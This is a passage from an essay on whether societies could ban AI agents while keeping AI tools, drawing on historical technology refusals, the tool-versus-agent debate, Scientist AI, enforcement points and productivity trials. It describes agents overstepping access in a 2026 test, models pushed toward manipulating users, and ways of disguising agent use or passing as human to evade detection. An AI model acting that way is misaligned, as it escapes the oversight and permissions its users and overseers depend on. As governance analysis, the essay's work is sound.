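| Landmine ban near Russia | Fell | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | At first | Yes |
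| Haredi ban on all internet use | Fell | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Soviet biological weapons | Broken from the start | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

The two groups differ most in whether the limit had a visible line, so that other people could see when someone crossed it. Seven of the eight limits that held clearly had one, compared with two of the seven that weakened or fell. Amish neighbours can see a car in the yard, for example, whereas a loan applicant can't see whether anybody read her file. Enforcement by peers or customers was also more common among the limits that held, at five of eight compared with two of seven.

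Every limit that held had at least a partial substitute for what people gave up. Most of the limits that failed also had one, so a substitute seems helpful but not sufficient.

Separate gatekeepers were about equally common in both groups. This is surprising because *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) presents veto power as a well-established way to restrain dangerous technologies, citing nuclear non-proliferation, medical ethics boards and export controls. A veto binds people more firmly than a written ethics review they can ignore, but whoever holds the veto can change their mind. Belgium had only a few reactors, which were easy to see, and its parliament made no profit from them, but parliament still repealed the nuclear phase-out because the country depended so heavily on nuclear power.

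For all seven limits that weakened or fell, the gain from breaking the limit alone was no longer clearly low by the end. Quieter aircraft made supersonic flight over land more attractive, and fear of Russia made landmines more attractive to its neighbours. The kosher phone and the limit on village guns are more encouraging, because they lasted despite strong temptation. In both cases, people nearby could recognise a breach and had the power to punish it.

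Regular review is found both where restraint lasted and where it did not. The Amish mostly use their twice-yearly meetings to reaffirm old rules, while each deadline for closing a Belgian reactor gave supporters of nuclear power another chance to ask for an extension.

If a society banned AI agents, AI tools would be a good substitute. Otherwise, the ban would start out much like Article 22, because outsiders couldn't easily see the line it drew and a firm could gain a lot by crossing it. Requiring banks to check for human approval would add a control point, but banks would still need a way to tell a person from a program.

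These comparisons are only suggestive. If the 15 cases were independent, a single feature would show a gap as large as the one for visible lines about 3.5% of the time by chance. With seven independent features, at least one would do so about a fifth of the time. The ratings are also partly judgements, made by someone who already knew how each case turned out. *Anarchist Automation* (2026), which proposes a 30-case study of how societies get rid of industrial harms, warns that when authors rate cases against their own theory, agreement is "close to guaranteed by construction". It calls for independent work that includes mixed cases, such as a harm with a good substitute but no regulation.

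### Refused, or just worse?

Some technologies on these lists may have failed because they weren't good enough. The early electric car is a disputed example. Around 1900, electric cars sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States. Maas attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. In an online comment on the essay, Gietelink Oldenziel calls this deeply implausible and suggests that limited batteries are a better explanation, since the energy batteries store for their weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020.

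Prices are better evidence of what buyers wanted in 1910 than that figure, which shows only how much room batteries had to improve. In 1912, a Ford Model T cost about $650 and an electric roadster about $1,750. Few farms had electricity. Touring required more range than batteries could provide, so the taste for touring and the weakness of batteries partly overlap as explanations.

Buyers who cared little about image could help separate the two explanations. British dairies ran electric milk floats for much of the twentieth century, but this example fits both equally well. Electric vehicles may have done well wherever masculinity didn't matter, or the floats may have succeeded because milk rounds are short and slow enough for batteries.

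Culture could still have made a difference early on. In a review of research on technological development, the economist Matt Clancy describes how a technology can gain an early lead by accident and keep it because success attracts more investment. If more drivers had bought electric cars in 1905, batteries might have improved sooner. But no group decided to do without electric cars, so their decline is poor evidence that a group could decide to do without agents.

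Nuclear power is harder to classify. Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* says most countries have built so few reactors since the 1990s because they cost too much. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise says that delays, cost overruns and lasting problems such as waste have repeatedly ended American hopes of a nuclear revival. AI Impacts argues that regulation caused much of the expense. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and South Korea builds them for about a quarter of the American cost. Both explanations may be right, because refusing a technology can make it expensive, and the expense can then make the refusal easy to maintain.

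### The cases nobody collected

AI Impacts looked only for technologies that people had resisted. Similarly, the University of Twente's *DiscGo* compares four deliberate phase-outs, including those of the pesticide DDT in farming and the incandescent light bulb. Such studies can show which features lasting refusals share, but not whether those features were just as common among technologies that spread anyway. In *Have we been here before?*, a paper on replacing fossil-fuel heating, Kerr and Winskel (2022) warn that arguments from similar cases tend to be "partial and anecdotal".

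Restraint looks rarer in a sample that wasn't selected for it. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) followed the use of 69 materials from 1960 to 2010 and found that it fell for only six. Four of these (asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium), or about 6% of the sample, declined because of legal limits on toxic substances.

That count misses selective refusals, in which people give up one use of a material and keep others. The lead in American petrol fell from about 2.4 grams per gallon in 1973 to almost nothing in 1999, while manufacturers kept putting lead in car batteries. Maas adds that technologies nobody built leave few records, so historians probably underestimate how often people held back. This is a fair point, but it is also hardest to prove that a technology would have been profitable when nobody built it.

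The lists contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. Chernobyl and Fukushima influenced nuclear policy in several countries at once, so Italy, Germany and Austria aren't three separate tests. Researchers who study AI governance also return to the same episodes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

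Many of the limits also haven't ended, so nobody knows how long they will last. In 2020, a researcher would have counted the Belgian phase-out and the landmine ban in Finland, Poland and the Baltic states as holding. Within five years, all of those governments had decided to abandon them. The 14-day rule and the ban on heritable gene editing count as successes today, but scientists and investors are pressing to change both.

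## Technical evidence: can the line between tool and agent be held

With most of the limits that lasted, other people could see when someone crossed the line. Whether that could be true of a limit on AI agents depends partly on how the software works. People who worried about advanced AI were arguing about this more than ten years before companies sold agents widely.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

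In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, which hoped to make a future superintelligence friendly. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He thought such an AI could instead work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

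Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step: calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains that action and the alternatives to a person, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution, and he believed this was possible for nearly all modern software. He expected advanced AI in this form to be extremely useful. Because it would have no goal of its own, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anybody.

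Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that the world would then need security measures to stop them, which makes the problem one of enforcement. He also suggested that a tool could gradually get more freedom to collect data, as people learned which human reviews they could safely skip. That is a reasonable way to run a research project, but the same process can lead a firm to raise its limit on automatic payments from £50 to £500.

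Karnofsky was right that the steps could be separated. A language model produces text, and separate software has to carry out any action. But he pictured a program whose scoring a user could inspect, and nobody can read a language model's reasons directly from the numbers that make it up. Developers also trained chatbots to give answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training pushes models toward influencing people instead of informing them, and cites chatbots that endorse vulnerable users' dangerous beliefs. So a system can mislead people without taking any action.

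### The pressure to remove the person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied that people would come to prefer agents because agents would be more profitable and more intelligent.

The argument about profit uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can become. Suppose an assistant takes 10 seconds to prepare a payment and the bookkeeper takes 60 seconds to check and send it. If a better model prepares the payment in one second, the total falls from 70 seconds to 61, so software that is ten times faster saves only 13% of the time. As models improve, the bookkeeper accounts for a larger share of the delay. With an agent that needs no check, the same improvement cuts the total from 10 seconds to one.

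Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. However, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is much easier to tell when the human has stopped helping than to tell whether a bookkeeper's judgement still improves a firm's payments.

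The argument about intelligence is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think. An agent can also do everything a tool can, by answering and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

Events have supported the argument that profit favors agents. Companies turned language models into agents soon after the models became good enough, and customers bought them. There is less support for the argument that acting makes models more intelligent, since models acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had written, without acting on anything. But developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks with many steps, and a chatbot that searches the web before answering is acting to improve its answer. People who refuse agents could keep much of this benefit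 by giving tools read-only access.

Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. This fits the history of other refusals, in which people sometimes resisted strong pressure for a long time.

### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a future in which many AI services each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Some would develop new services. Together, the services could do anything a single, general AI agent could, so Drexler saw no compelling reason to build one.

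He also doubted that competition would force people to give up their most important decisions. Guiding a missile or trading shares requires speed, so he expected machines to take over those tasks. But an AI system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader can choose among them with little delay. Existing weapons rules fit this prediction fairly well, since navies let guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, while American and Chinese leaders have said that people should control nuclear weapons.

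The market developed differently. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on three families of general-purpose models. Companies mostly build a narrow service by giving one of these models a short list of commands, and the owner can lengthen that list at any time. Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Drexler's "services" also differ from tools in the sense used here. Software that pays valid invoices by itself has a limited task, so he could count it as a service, although it acts without approval. A society could allow narrow agents and refuse general ones, but its bookkeepers would still lose their work to the narrow ones.

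### How a scaffold makes an agent

The scaffold that paid the building firm's invoices ran whatever command the model named, added the result to the text and called the model again with the longer text. The same loop works with a model that can only answer questions. To rebook a builder's late timber delivery, the model might first name the command for looking up the order. Once the text includes the order, the model might name the command for requesting a new date. The model keeps no memory between calls, but the text it receives each time contains everything that has happened so far. The scaffold stops when the model answers that the delivery is rebooked, or after a set number of calls.

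A tool could give every answer the model gives in this process. If an employee did the program's part, typing in each command and copying the results back to the model, a person would be taking every action. When a few dozen lines of code replace the employee, the same model giving the same answers becomes part of an agent.

The list of commands limits what the agent can do only if each command is narrow. If one command lets the model write and run its own code on a computer with internet access, the agent may be able to make a payment even without a payment command. In the July 2026 test, some agents used a connection meant for downloading software to contact strangers.

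A scaffold doesn't guarantee a good agent. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate over many steps. A model that chooses correctly 95% of the time at each step and can't recover from a mistake will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99%, it will succeed 82% of the time. Developers therefore train models specifically to use software and notice their own mistakes, and agents built on these models work much better.

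### Two different bans

A government could ban agentic models, meaning models trained to carry out long tasks, or agentic deployments, in which someone connects a model to accounts or machines and lets it act.

If a society banned only models trained to act as agents, companies could still build agents by putting scaffolds around models trained to answer questions. These agents would make more mistakes, but they might be good enough to pay invoices. If it banned only the deployment of agents, developers could still train models for long tasks and sell them as chatbots, which anyone willing to break the law could use as excellent agents.

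The ban on deployments is closer to what most supporters of refusal want, because it covers the payment but still allows the drafting assistant. The ban on models would be easier to enforce against a few large developers, but it would probably make some tools worse, because a model that has learned to complete long programming tasks is likely to give better programming advice.

Better tools can also make a later switch to agents more abrupt. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools. It warns that if tools become very good at planning before anyone builds agents, the first agents will be dangerous immediately. As one response, it considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools. This seems too drastic now that agents are already common. But the warning applies to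 any country that refuses agents for ten years while its tools improve, and the gain from breaking the limit on agents would grow every year.

### Choosing a level of autonomy

Scales of autonomy offer several places to draw the line between tool and agent, but they measure different things. Lassiter and Bent include a scale whose first level, "restricted autonomy", covers a system that can do one automated task, and whose highest level covers a system that can do every task without oversight. An assistant that only pays invoices, and does so without asking anyone, would be at the first level of this scale. It would be at the fourth or fifth level of Feng and colleagues' scale, which grades the user's role. A law that banned "high autonomy" would have to specify which scale it used.

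*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) rates each agent separately on its autonomy, its power to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can do. This describes the invoice assistant more fairly than a single number would, because the assistant has high autonomy but simple goals and a narrow range. Separate ratings help match rules to risks, but they also give a legislature even more places to draw a line and companies more places to ask for exceptions.

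Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) propose a more definite limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that the risks to people, including to their safety, privacy and security, grow as people give a system more control, but they accept less autonomous agents and see benefits in them.

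Their limit has a sound technical basis, because an agent that can write and run any code is no longer confined to a list of commands. But writing and running code is also among the most popular uses of agents. A programming agent may stay within the limit on an isolated computer but exceed it with an open internet connection, so an inspector would have to examine the computer as well as the agent. The limit would also permit the assistant that pays invoices, as long as it used only fixed commands.

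Someone would also have to test an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer seeking a certificate submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and that an independent body then test it. In their proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds, it is at the fifth level. If it fails, a person gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help until it succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

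This test could misclassify incompetence as restraint. An agent that waits for permission will fail without a user and correctly get a low rating, but an agent that never asks permission and botches the task could get the same rating. An inspector concerned about unauthorised payments needs to know whether the agent tried to make one, even if it failed.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to change the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build the system with $40 million from donors. LawZero's research page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and "affordances", or what a system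 is able to do. Withholding a bank login removes an affordance, and Scientist AI is supposed to remove the goals as well.

Bengio and colleagues' method starts with the training data. Ordinary models learn to continue text as people would, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. For Scientist AI, software would first rewrite the text. If a website claims that a bridge is safe, the rewritten version would record that the website made this claim on a certain date. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts, so the model would have to estimate whether the bridge is safe.

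The central model, the Predictor, then learns to give the probability that a statement is true given all the data. A companion program, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, such as that inspectors found no cracks. The Predictor estimates how likely each of these is and uses them to improve its answer. They also give a person some reasoning to check.

Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecaster rewarded whenever its forecasts come true could learn to make them come true, for instance by predicting a run on a healthy bank. The Predictor may estimate that publishing a forecast would start a run, but nobody would adjust the Predictor based on whether a run happened.

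Finally, ordinary software checks each answer before release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is above a set threshold, the software withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. They group possible Predictors by how well each fits the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because a disastrous plan would need many coordinated errors, and *C* to be small because training doesn't reward such a plan. They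 base both expectations on arguments about a design rather than measurements of a trained system. They also have only a list of requirements for the step that rewrites the data, not yet a finished algorithm.

There is little experimental evidence that Scientist AI works. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed only one experiment, which tested existing language models with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence and asked them which sentence it was. All the models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. This may help researchers understand whether models can recognise that they are in training, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI works. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

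Someone could build an agent around even a perfect Scientist AI. A program could list a hundred possible commands and use the AI to estimate, for each one, how likely the builder is to get his timber by Friday if the program runs it. The program would then run the most promising command, record the result and repeat the process. This is the agent Karnofsky describes, except that its first step produces unusually honest predictions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule out such use, and they leave the safety of such programs and the problem of deliberate misuse to other work.

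A related worry is that the system could recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, another online post, points out that if somebody asks a tool for the best plan, the tool itself is one of the most effective resources available, so the best plan may be to let it act. A Scientist AI could give this advice truthfully and without any wish for power, and a manager under competitive pressure might well follow it.

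The design would still have an advantage over today's agents, because the goal would be in the scaffold, where an auditor could read it, instead of hidden in the model. That would ease the fear of losing control, though it wouldn't protect the bookkeeper's job.

LawZero's own plans also focus more on making agents safer than on refusing them. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, published in The Logic, describes LawZero's immediate aim as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The guardrail would estimate whether another system's next action might cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. If this works, it may weaken the case for banning agents, much as quieter aircraft weakened the case for the ban on supersonic flight.

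### Four places to enforce a limit

Somebody has to enforce the line between tool and agent, wherever it is drawn. An enforcer could act when a developer trains a model, when customers use the model through the developer's service, when somebody runs a scaffold, or when an agent tries to enter an account. The choice matters especially because anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

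| Place | What someone can observe | Who could enforce the limit | Effect of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Large purchases of chips and, with inspections, training methods | Governments, chip suppliers | Models already released stay available, and others can train them further |
| Developer's service | Requests, lists of commands, long series of calls | The developer, under a contract or law | Users can avoid the service entirely |
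| Scaffold | Code, permissions and logs, mostly inside the firm | Employers, auditors, professional boards | Little change, since the scaffold was already in the user's hands |
| Accounts | Logins, behaviour, proof of approval | Banks, websites, public agencies | Little change, since the service doesn't need to know which model is in use |

Training the most advanced models takes so many chips that a government would have few developers to supervise. But inspectors couldn't tell from the number of chips what a developer is training a model to do. They would have to see which tasks the model practises and what earns a reward, and decide whether learning to fix a large program counts as training an agent. Once a developer has released a model's files, no inspector can recall all the copies, and training the model further usually costs far less than building one from scratch.

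The developer's service is, in theory, a promising place to control agents, because few companies supply the models behind the widely used ones. An agent's requests also tend to look different from a person's. They contain lists of commands, arrive at all hours, and repeat the same text with a new result added each time. A developer could block these requests or suspend the customer, but a customer can disguise them as ordinary questions, for example by asking what a sensible clerk would do next. Aggressive blocking would also affect people who just ask many questions. Developers earn money from agents too, so they would have little reason to search carefully for agent use unless a law required it.

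A small firm can build an agent on an open-weight model without asking the developer for permission. Chinese companies have also released free software for building agents. DigiChina reports that Alibaba released Qwen-Agent in January 2025 for use with its Qwen models, and that Tencent later published a framework called Youtu-Agent, reportedly built on a model from another company, DeepSeek. At the time of that report, China's rules specifically about agents were mostly non-binding standards, so an international ban would have required Chinese companies to change their practices.

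An employer can easily inspect a scaffold by reading its code, listing the accounts it may use and keeping a log of every command. This makes the scaffold a good place for a firm or a profession to enforce its own limit. A government would have much more trouble finding a scaffold that an employee had written on a laptop, unless somebody reported it or it caused an accident.

Limits on accounts work the same way whatever model an agent uses. A website can give software read-only access, and a public agency can require a person to confirm each application, without needing to know whether the request came from Claude or from a model on somebody's own computer. But an agent that plans a firm's work, answers internal messages or rewrites its software may never need an outside account. These limits can therefore protect banks and strangers, but they can't preserve most of the office jobs that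 agents might replace.

### Telling agents from people

A limit on accounts also requires services to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. For years, websites have tried to keep software out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out the pictures that contain traffic lights. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues (2023) asked 1,400 people to solve 14,000 puzzles in total. People got between 50% and 85% right, depending on the type of puzzle, while programs in earlier studies had got between 85% and 100% right. The test conditions differed for people and programs, but the results suggest that puzzles hard enough to keep out software would keep out people too.

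In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) describe an image-recognition program that solved all the picture puzzles in a widely used Google system. Earlier programs had solved 68% to 71%. They also found that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whether a visitor was human. An agent that works in its owner's browser has the owner's cookies and history, so it may look like a human visitor.

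Conversation is no better as a test. In an experiment by Jones and Bergen (2025), participants chatted by text with a person and a program for five minutes, then guessed which was the person. When the researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, participants took it for the person 73% of the time.

These studies measured whether software could pass a test, not what share of agents a real bank or shop catches. Services have good reason to keep such figures from people who want to evade detection. They can also check other signs, such as typing rhythm, mouse movements and click speed, although developers can make agents imitate a person's.

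Where agents are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more people than agents. Suppose a service has a million visits a day and agents make 1% of them. A detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people will flag 9,500 agents and 19,800 people. If the service blocks everyone flagged, about two thirds of those blocked will be human, and many of them will complain. Its operators will be tempted to make the detector less strict, which would let more agents through.

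A service can avoid much of this guesswork by asking for proof of approval, such as requiring the account holder to touch a phone or security key before each payment. Software can't do this by itself, so an agent would have to wait for its owner. But the key detects only the touch, so it can't show that the owner has read the invoice.

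## Productivity evidence: what it costs to refuse agents

Touching a security key before every payment takes time, so a firm has a reason to let its agent pay alone. In the penalty formula, *g* is the size of that incentive, which here is the advantage of agents over tools.

Most productivity research compares AI with no AI, rather than agents with tools. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers, half of whom received an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 31% less time on email, a saving of 3.6 hours a week. People who refused agents could keep a saving like this, so it doesn't count as productivity lost by refusing them.

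### Trials of AI against no AI

The best-known trial in software also compares AI with no AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

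That result is now mostly out of date, because the developers used models from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which one compared to "trying to get across the city walking". Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand.

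*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated a saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. Developers were most likely to hold back those tasks, so the gap suggests how much holding back tasks affects the overall estimate.

The developers' reluctance is itself evidence of temptation, since METR was paying them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose. It doesn't show how they would feel about giving up only agents. Their estimates of the benefit are also hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and found that they typically believed AI had tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

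### Trials of agents against tools

A few studies compare agents with the kind of AI tools that a society refusing agents would keep. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues asked 20 students to solve programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions, and with OpenHands, an agent that wrote files, ran programs and corrected its own mistakes. The students got 25% of the tasks right with Copilot and 60% with the agent. A correct solution took 25 minutes of a student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent.

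However, the whole job took about 28 minutes with the agent, so the students gained only if they had something else to do while they waited. More than half said they understood Copilot's work better than the agent's. The trial was small, and three of its four authors worked for the company that makes OpenHands. But the students used Copilot regularly and had never used an agent, which should have favoured Copilot.

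A much larger study comes from Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine and an agent called Computer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) draws on 10,000 cases in which a user sent almost the same request to both. It estimates that the average task took 269 minutes with the search engine and 36 with the agent, and that the agent reduced the cost by 94%.

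These figures probably exaggerate what people would lose by refusing agents. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that they modelled the 269 minutes instead of observing them. They assumed that a person with the search engine would do everything except the research by hand. A person who refuses agents could still ask a chatbot to draft the report, write the formulas and prepare the slides, and would need much less than 269 minutes.

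The measured gains in customer service are more modest. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested an assistant that suggested replies for its staff to send, edit or ignore. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that among 5,940 new workers, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and slightly raised customers' ratings. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its staff in February 2024. That August, the company tested an agent that handled standard requests by itself while a worker supervised. The control group in this second trial was therefore probably using the suggestion tool, in which case the trial compared an agent with a tool.

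Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the second trial, which had 647 workers, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Chats simple enough for the agent became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Only 6% of chats were that simple, so chats as a whole became 3.2% shorter. The agent finished 35% of its chats without human help. When a worker took over a chat because the customer was already annoyed, it lasted 41% longer than a similar chat that a person had handled from the start.

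Alibaba may have saved more than 3.2% on staff, because the length of a chat isn't the same as the labour it takes. Agents have also improved a lot since 2024, so a newer test would help. Harvard Business School registered one in February 2026. In *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026), about 2,000 employees of a large company were to do the same work with either agents or an ordinary Microsoft assistant. The registration gives no results.

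### More code, but not many more products

Writing code faster doesn't necessarily give a company more to sell. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers as they adopted three generations of AI. Developers made 40% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program) after adopting autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, and 180% more once they had also adopted agents. Agents therefore doubled commits compared with autocomplete alone (2.8 divided by 1.4).

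The number of finished releases rose far less, by about 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all the tools, including agents. By this measure, a company that kept autocomplete but refused agents would publish about five releases for every six from a rival that used both. Permitted tools better than autocomplete would narrow the gap, but newer agents may have widened it again.

Demirer and colleagues blame the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for this work. If code (*C*) and human work (*H*) matter equally and both start at 1, output in a simple version of their model is

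((*C*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. As long as people have to review and launch everything, a software company loses fairly little output by refusing agents. But under the same formula, the next large gain comes from letting software do the reviewing too.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found an even smaller advantage when they studied whole projects. Projects that were new to AI made 36% more commits after adopting agents, but projects that already used AI code editors made only 3% more, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Some of those editors contain agents themselves, so these projects may already have had part of the gain from agents before the researchers started measuring.

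### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most impressive result comes from a single project, Bun, a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude agents to translate about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *The Rustification of Bun*, an online post about the project, puts the AI bill at about $165,000 and quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

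Sumner thought that a rewrite by hand would also have stopped the team from fixing bugs or adding features for that year. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, he ran about 50 agent workflows, which at their peak wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

For comparison, the software company Sentry converted 95,000 lines in 2021 without AI help. It took a year and a half, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimates the cost at $2 million to $4 million, or $21 to $42 a line. Bun's AI bill was about 31 cents a line, though that leaves out salaries and the two jobs were different.

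The Bun rewrite relied on agents acting without a person approving each change. Sumner's agents wrote over a million lines of Rust. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 2,000 hours to check them, more than a working year. A rule that a person must read every line before accepting it would have removed nearly all the gain, even if the AI drafted the code instantly.

Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old version shows exactly what the new one should do. Bun also had a large set of automatic tests already, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes trial runs and a system in which agents criticised one another's work. An agent could make many mistakes, learn of each within minutes and fix it before any customer noticed. The building firm has no such test for a false invoice, which may look perfect. The firm finds out only when the real supplier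 asks to be paid.

### How often people let agents run

Many users already let agents work with little supervision. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang's online summary of the Perplexity study, reports that the agent asked for approval at least once in 24% of sessions. Users stopped the agent in 3.7% of sessions, about as often as they stopped the search engine, although the agent ran for much longer.

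Programmers seem to be at least as trusting. Hyrax (2026), which sells automatic code checking, cites a report by the code editor company Cursor in which 36% of agents' changes bypassed manual review. In June 2026, 81% of Cursor's most active customers used subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs), compared with 15% of typical customers. A limit on agents would therefore affect a minority of programmers much more than the rest, and that minority would have the most reason to evade it.

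Broader surveys are less reliable. Wang and colleagues cite one in which 35% of executives said their companies had adopted AI agents by 2023. Few companies were selling agents then, so many of the executives probably meant something simpler.

### Pressure without a competitor

An institution can face pressure to drop human approval even if it has no rivals. Rudolf Rojas, who manages technology programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, discussed keeping a person involved in AI tasks at a conference in October 2026. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes him as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

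Rojas would allow agents only minimal access and monitor the networks they use. An official from US Customs and Border Protection disagreed, arguing that whoever hands over the power remains responsible for the consequences. Competition can't explain Rojas's position, because the Department of Agriculture has no competitors, but staff cuts are enough to explain it. If a department loses a fifth of its staff and keeps all its work, everyone left has 25% more to do, and reading what software has already prepared is easy to skip.

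### What agents cost

Agents also have drawbacks, some of which make adopting them less tempting. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a 2025 comparison by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, found that agents worked about 90% faster and more cheaply than people but did worse work and sometimes made up data. It also found that people who used AI to help with parts of their usual work became 24% faster. PPC Land reports that handing work over to AI slowed people down by 18% once they had checked the results. If that were still true, refusing agents would save money, but the figure came from only 48 workers, and newer agents make fewer mistakes.

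Agarwal and colleagues found that after software projects adopted agents, automatic checks flagged about 18% more possible problems and the code became about 39% more complex, which makes later changes harder. AI tools can do similar damage. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes a study in which the use of Cursor's editor led to 30% more warnings and 41% more complexity. A company that refused agents but kept such tools might therefore still have these problems.

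Security failures and legal liability are harder to include in an average. Suppose an agent causes a disaster once in every 10,000 tasks. A trial with 800 tasks has an 8% chance of including one, so most trials would make the agent look safer than it is. A firm usually has to pay for the harm its software causes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An agent that can spend money or sign contracts could cost a firm much more.

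### The price of a click

A hypothetical firm illustrates what human approval might cost. It pays 240 invoices a day, 250 working days a year. Its staff cost £20 an hour, and its software costs the same with or without human approval.

| Who pays the invoices | Staff time per invoice | Staff hours a year | Staff cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
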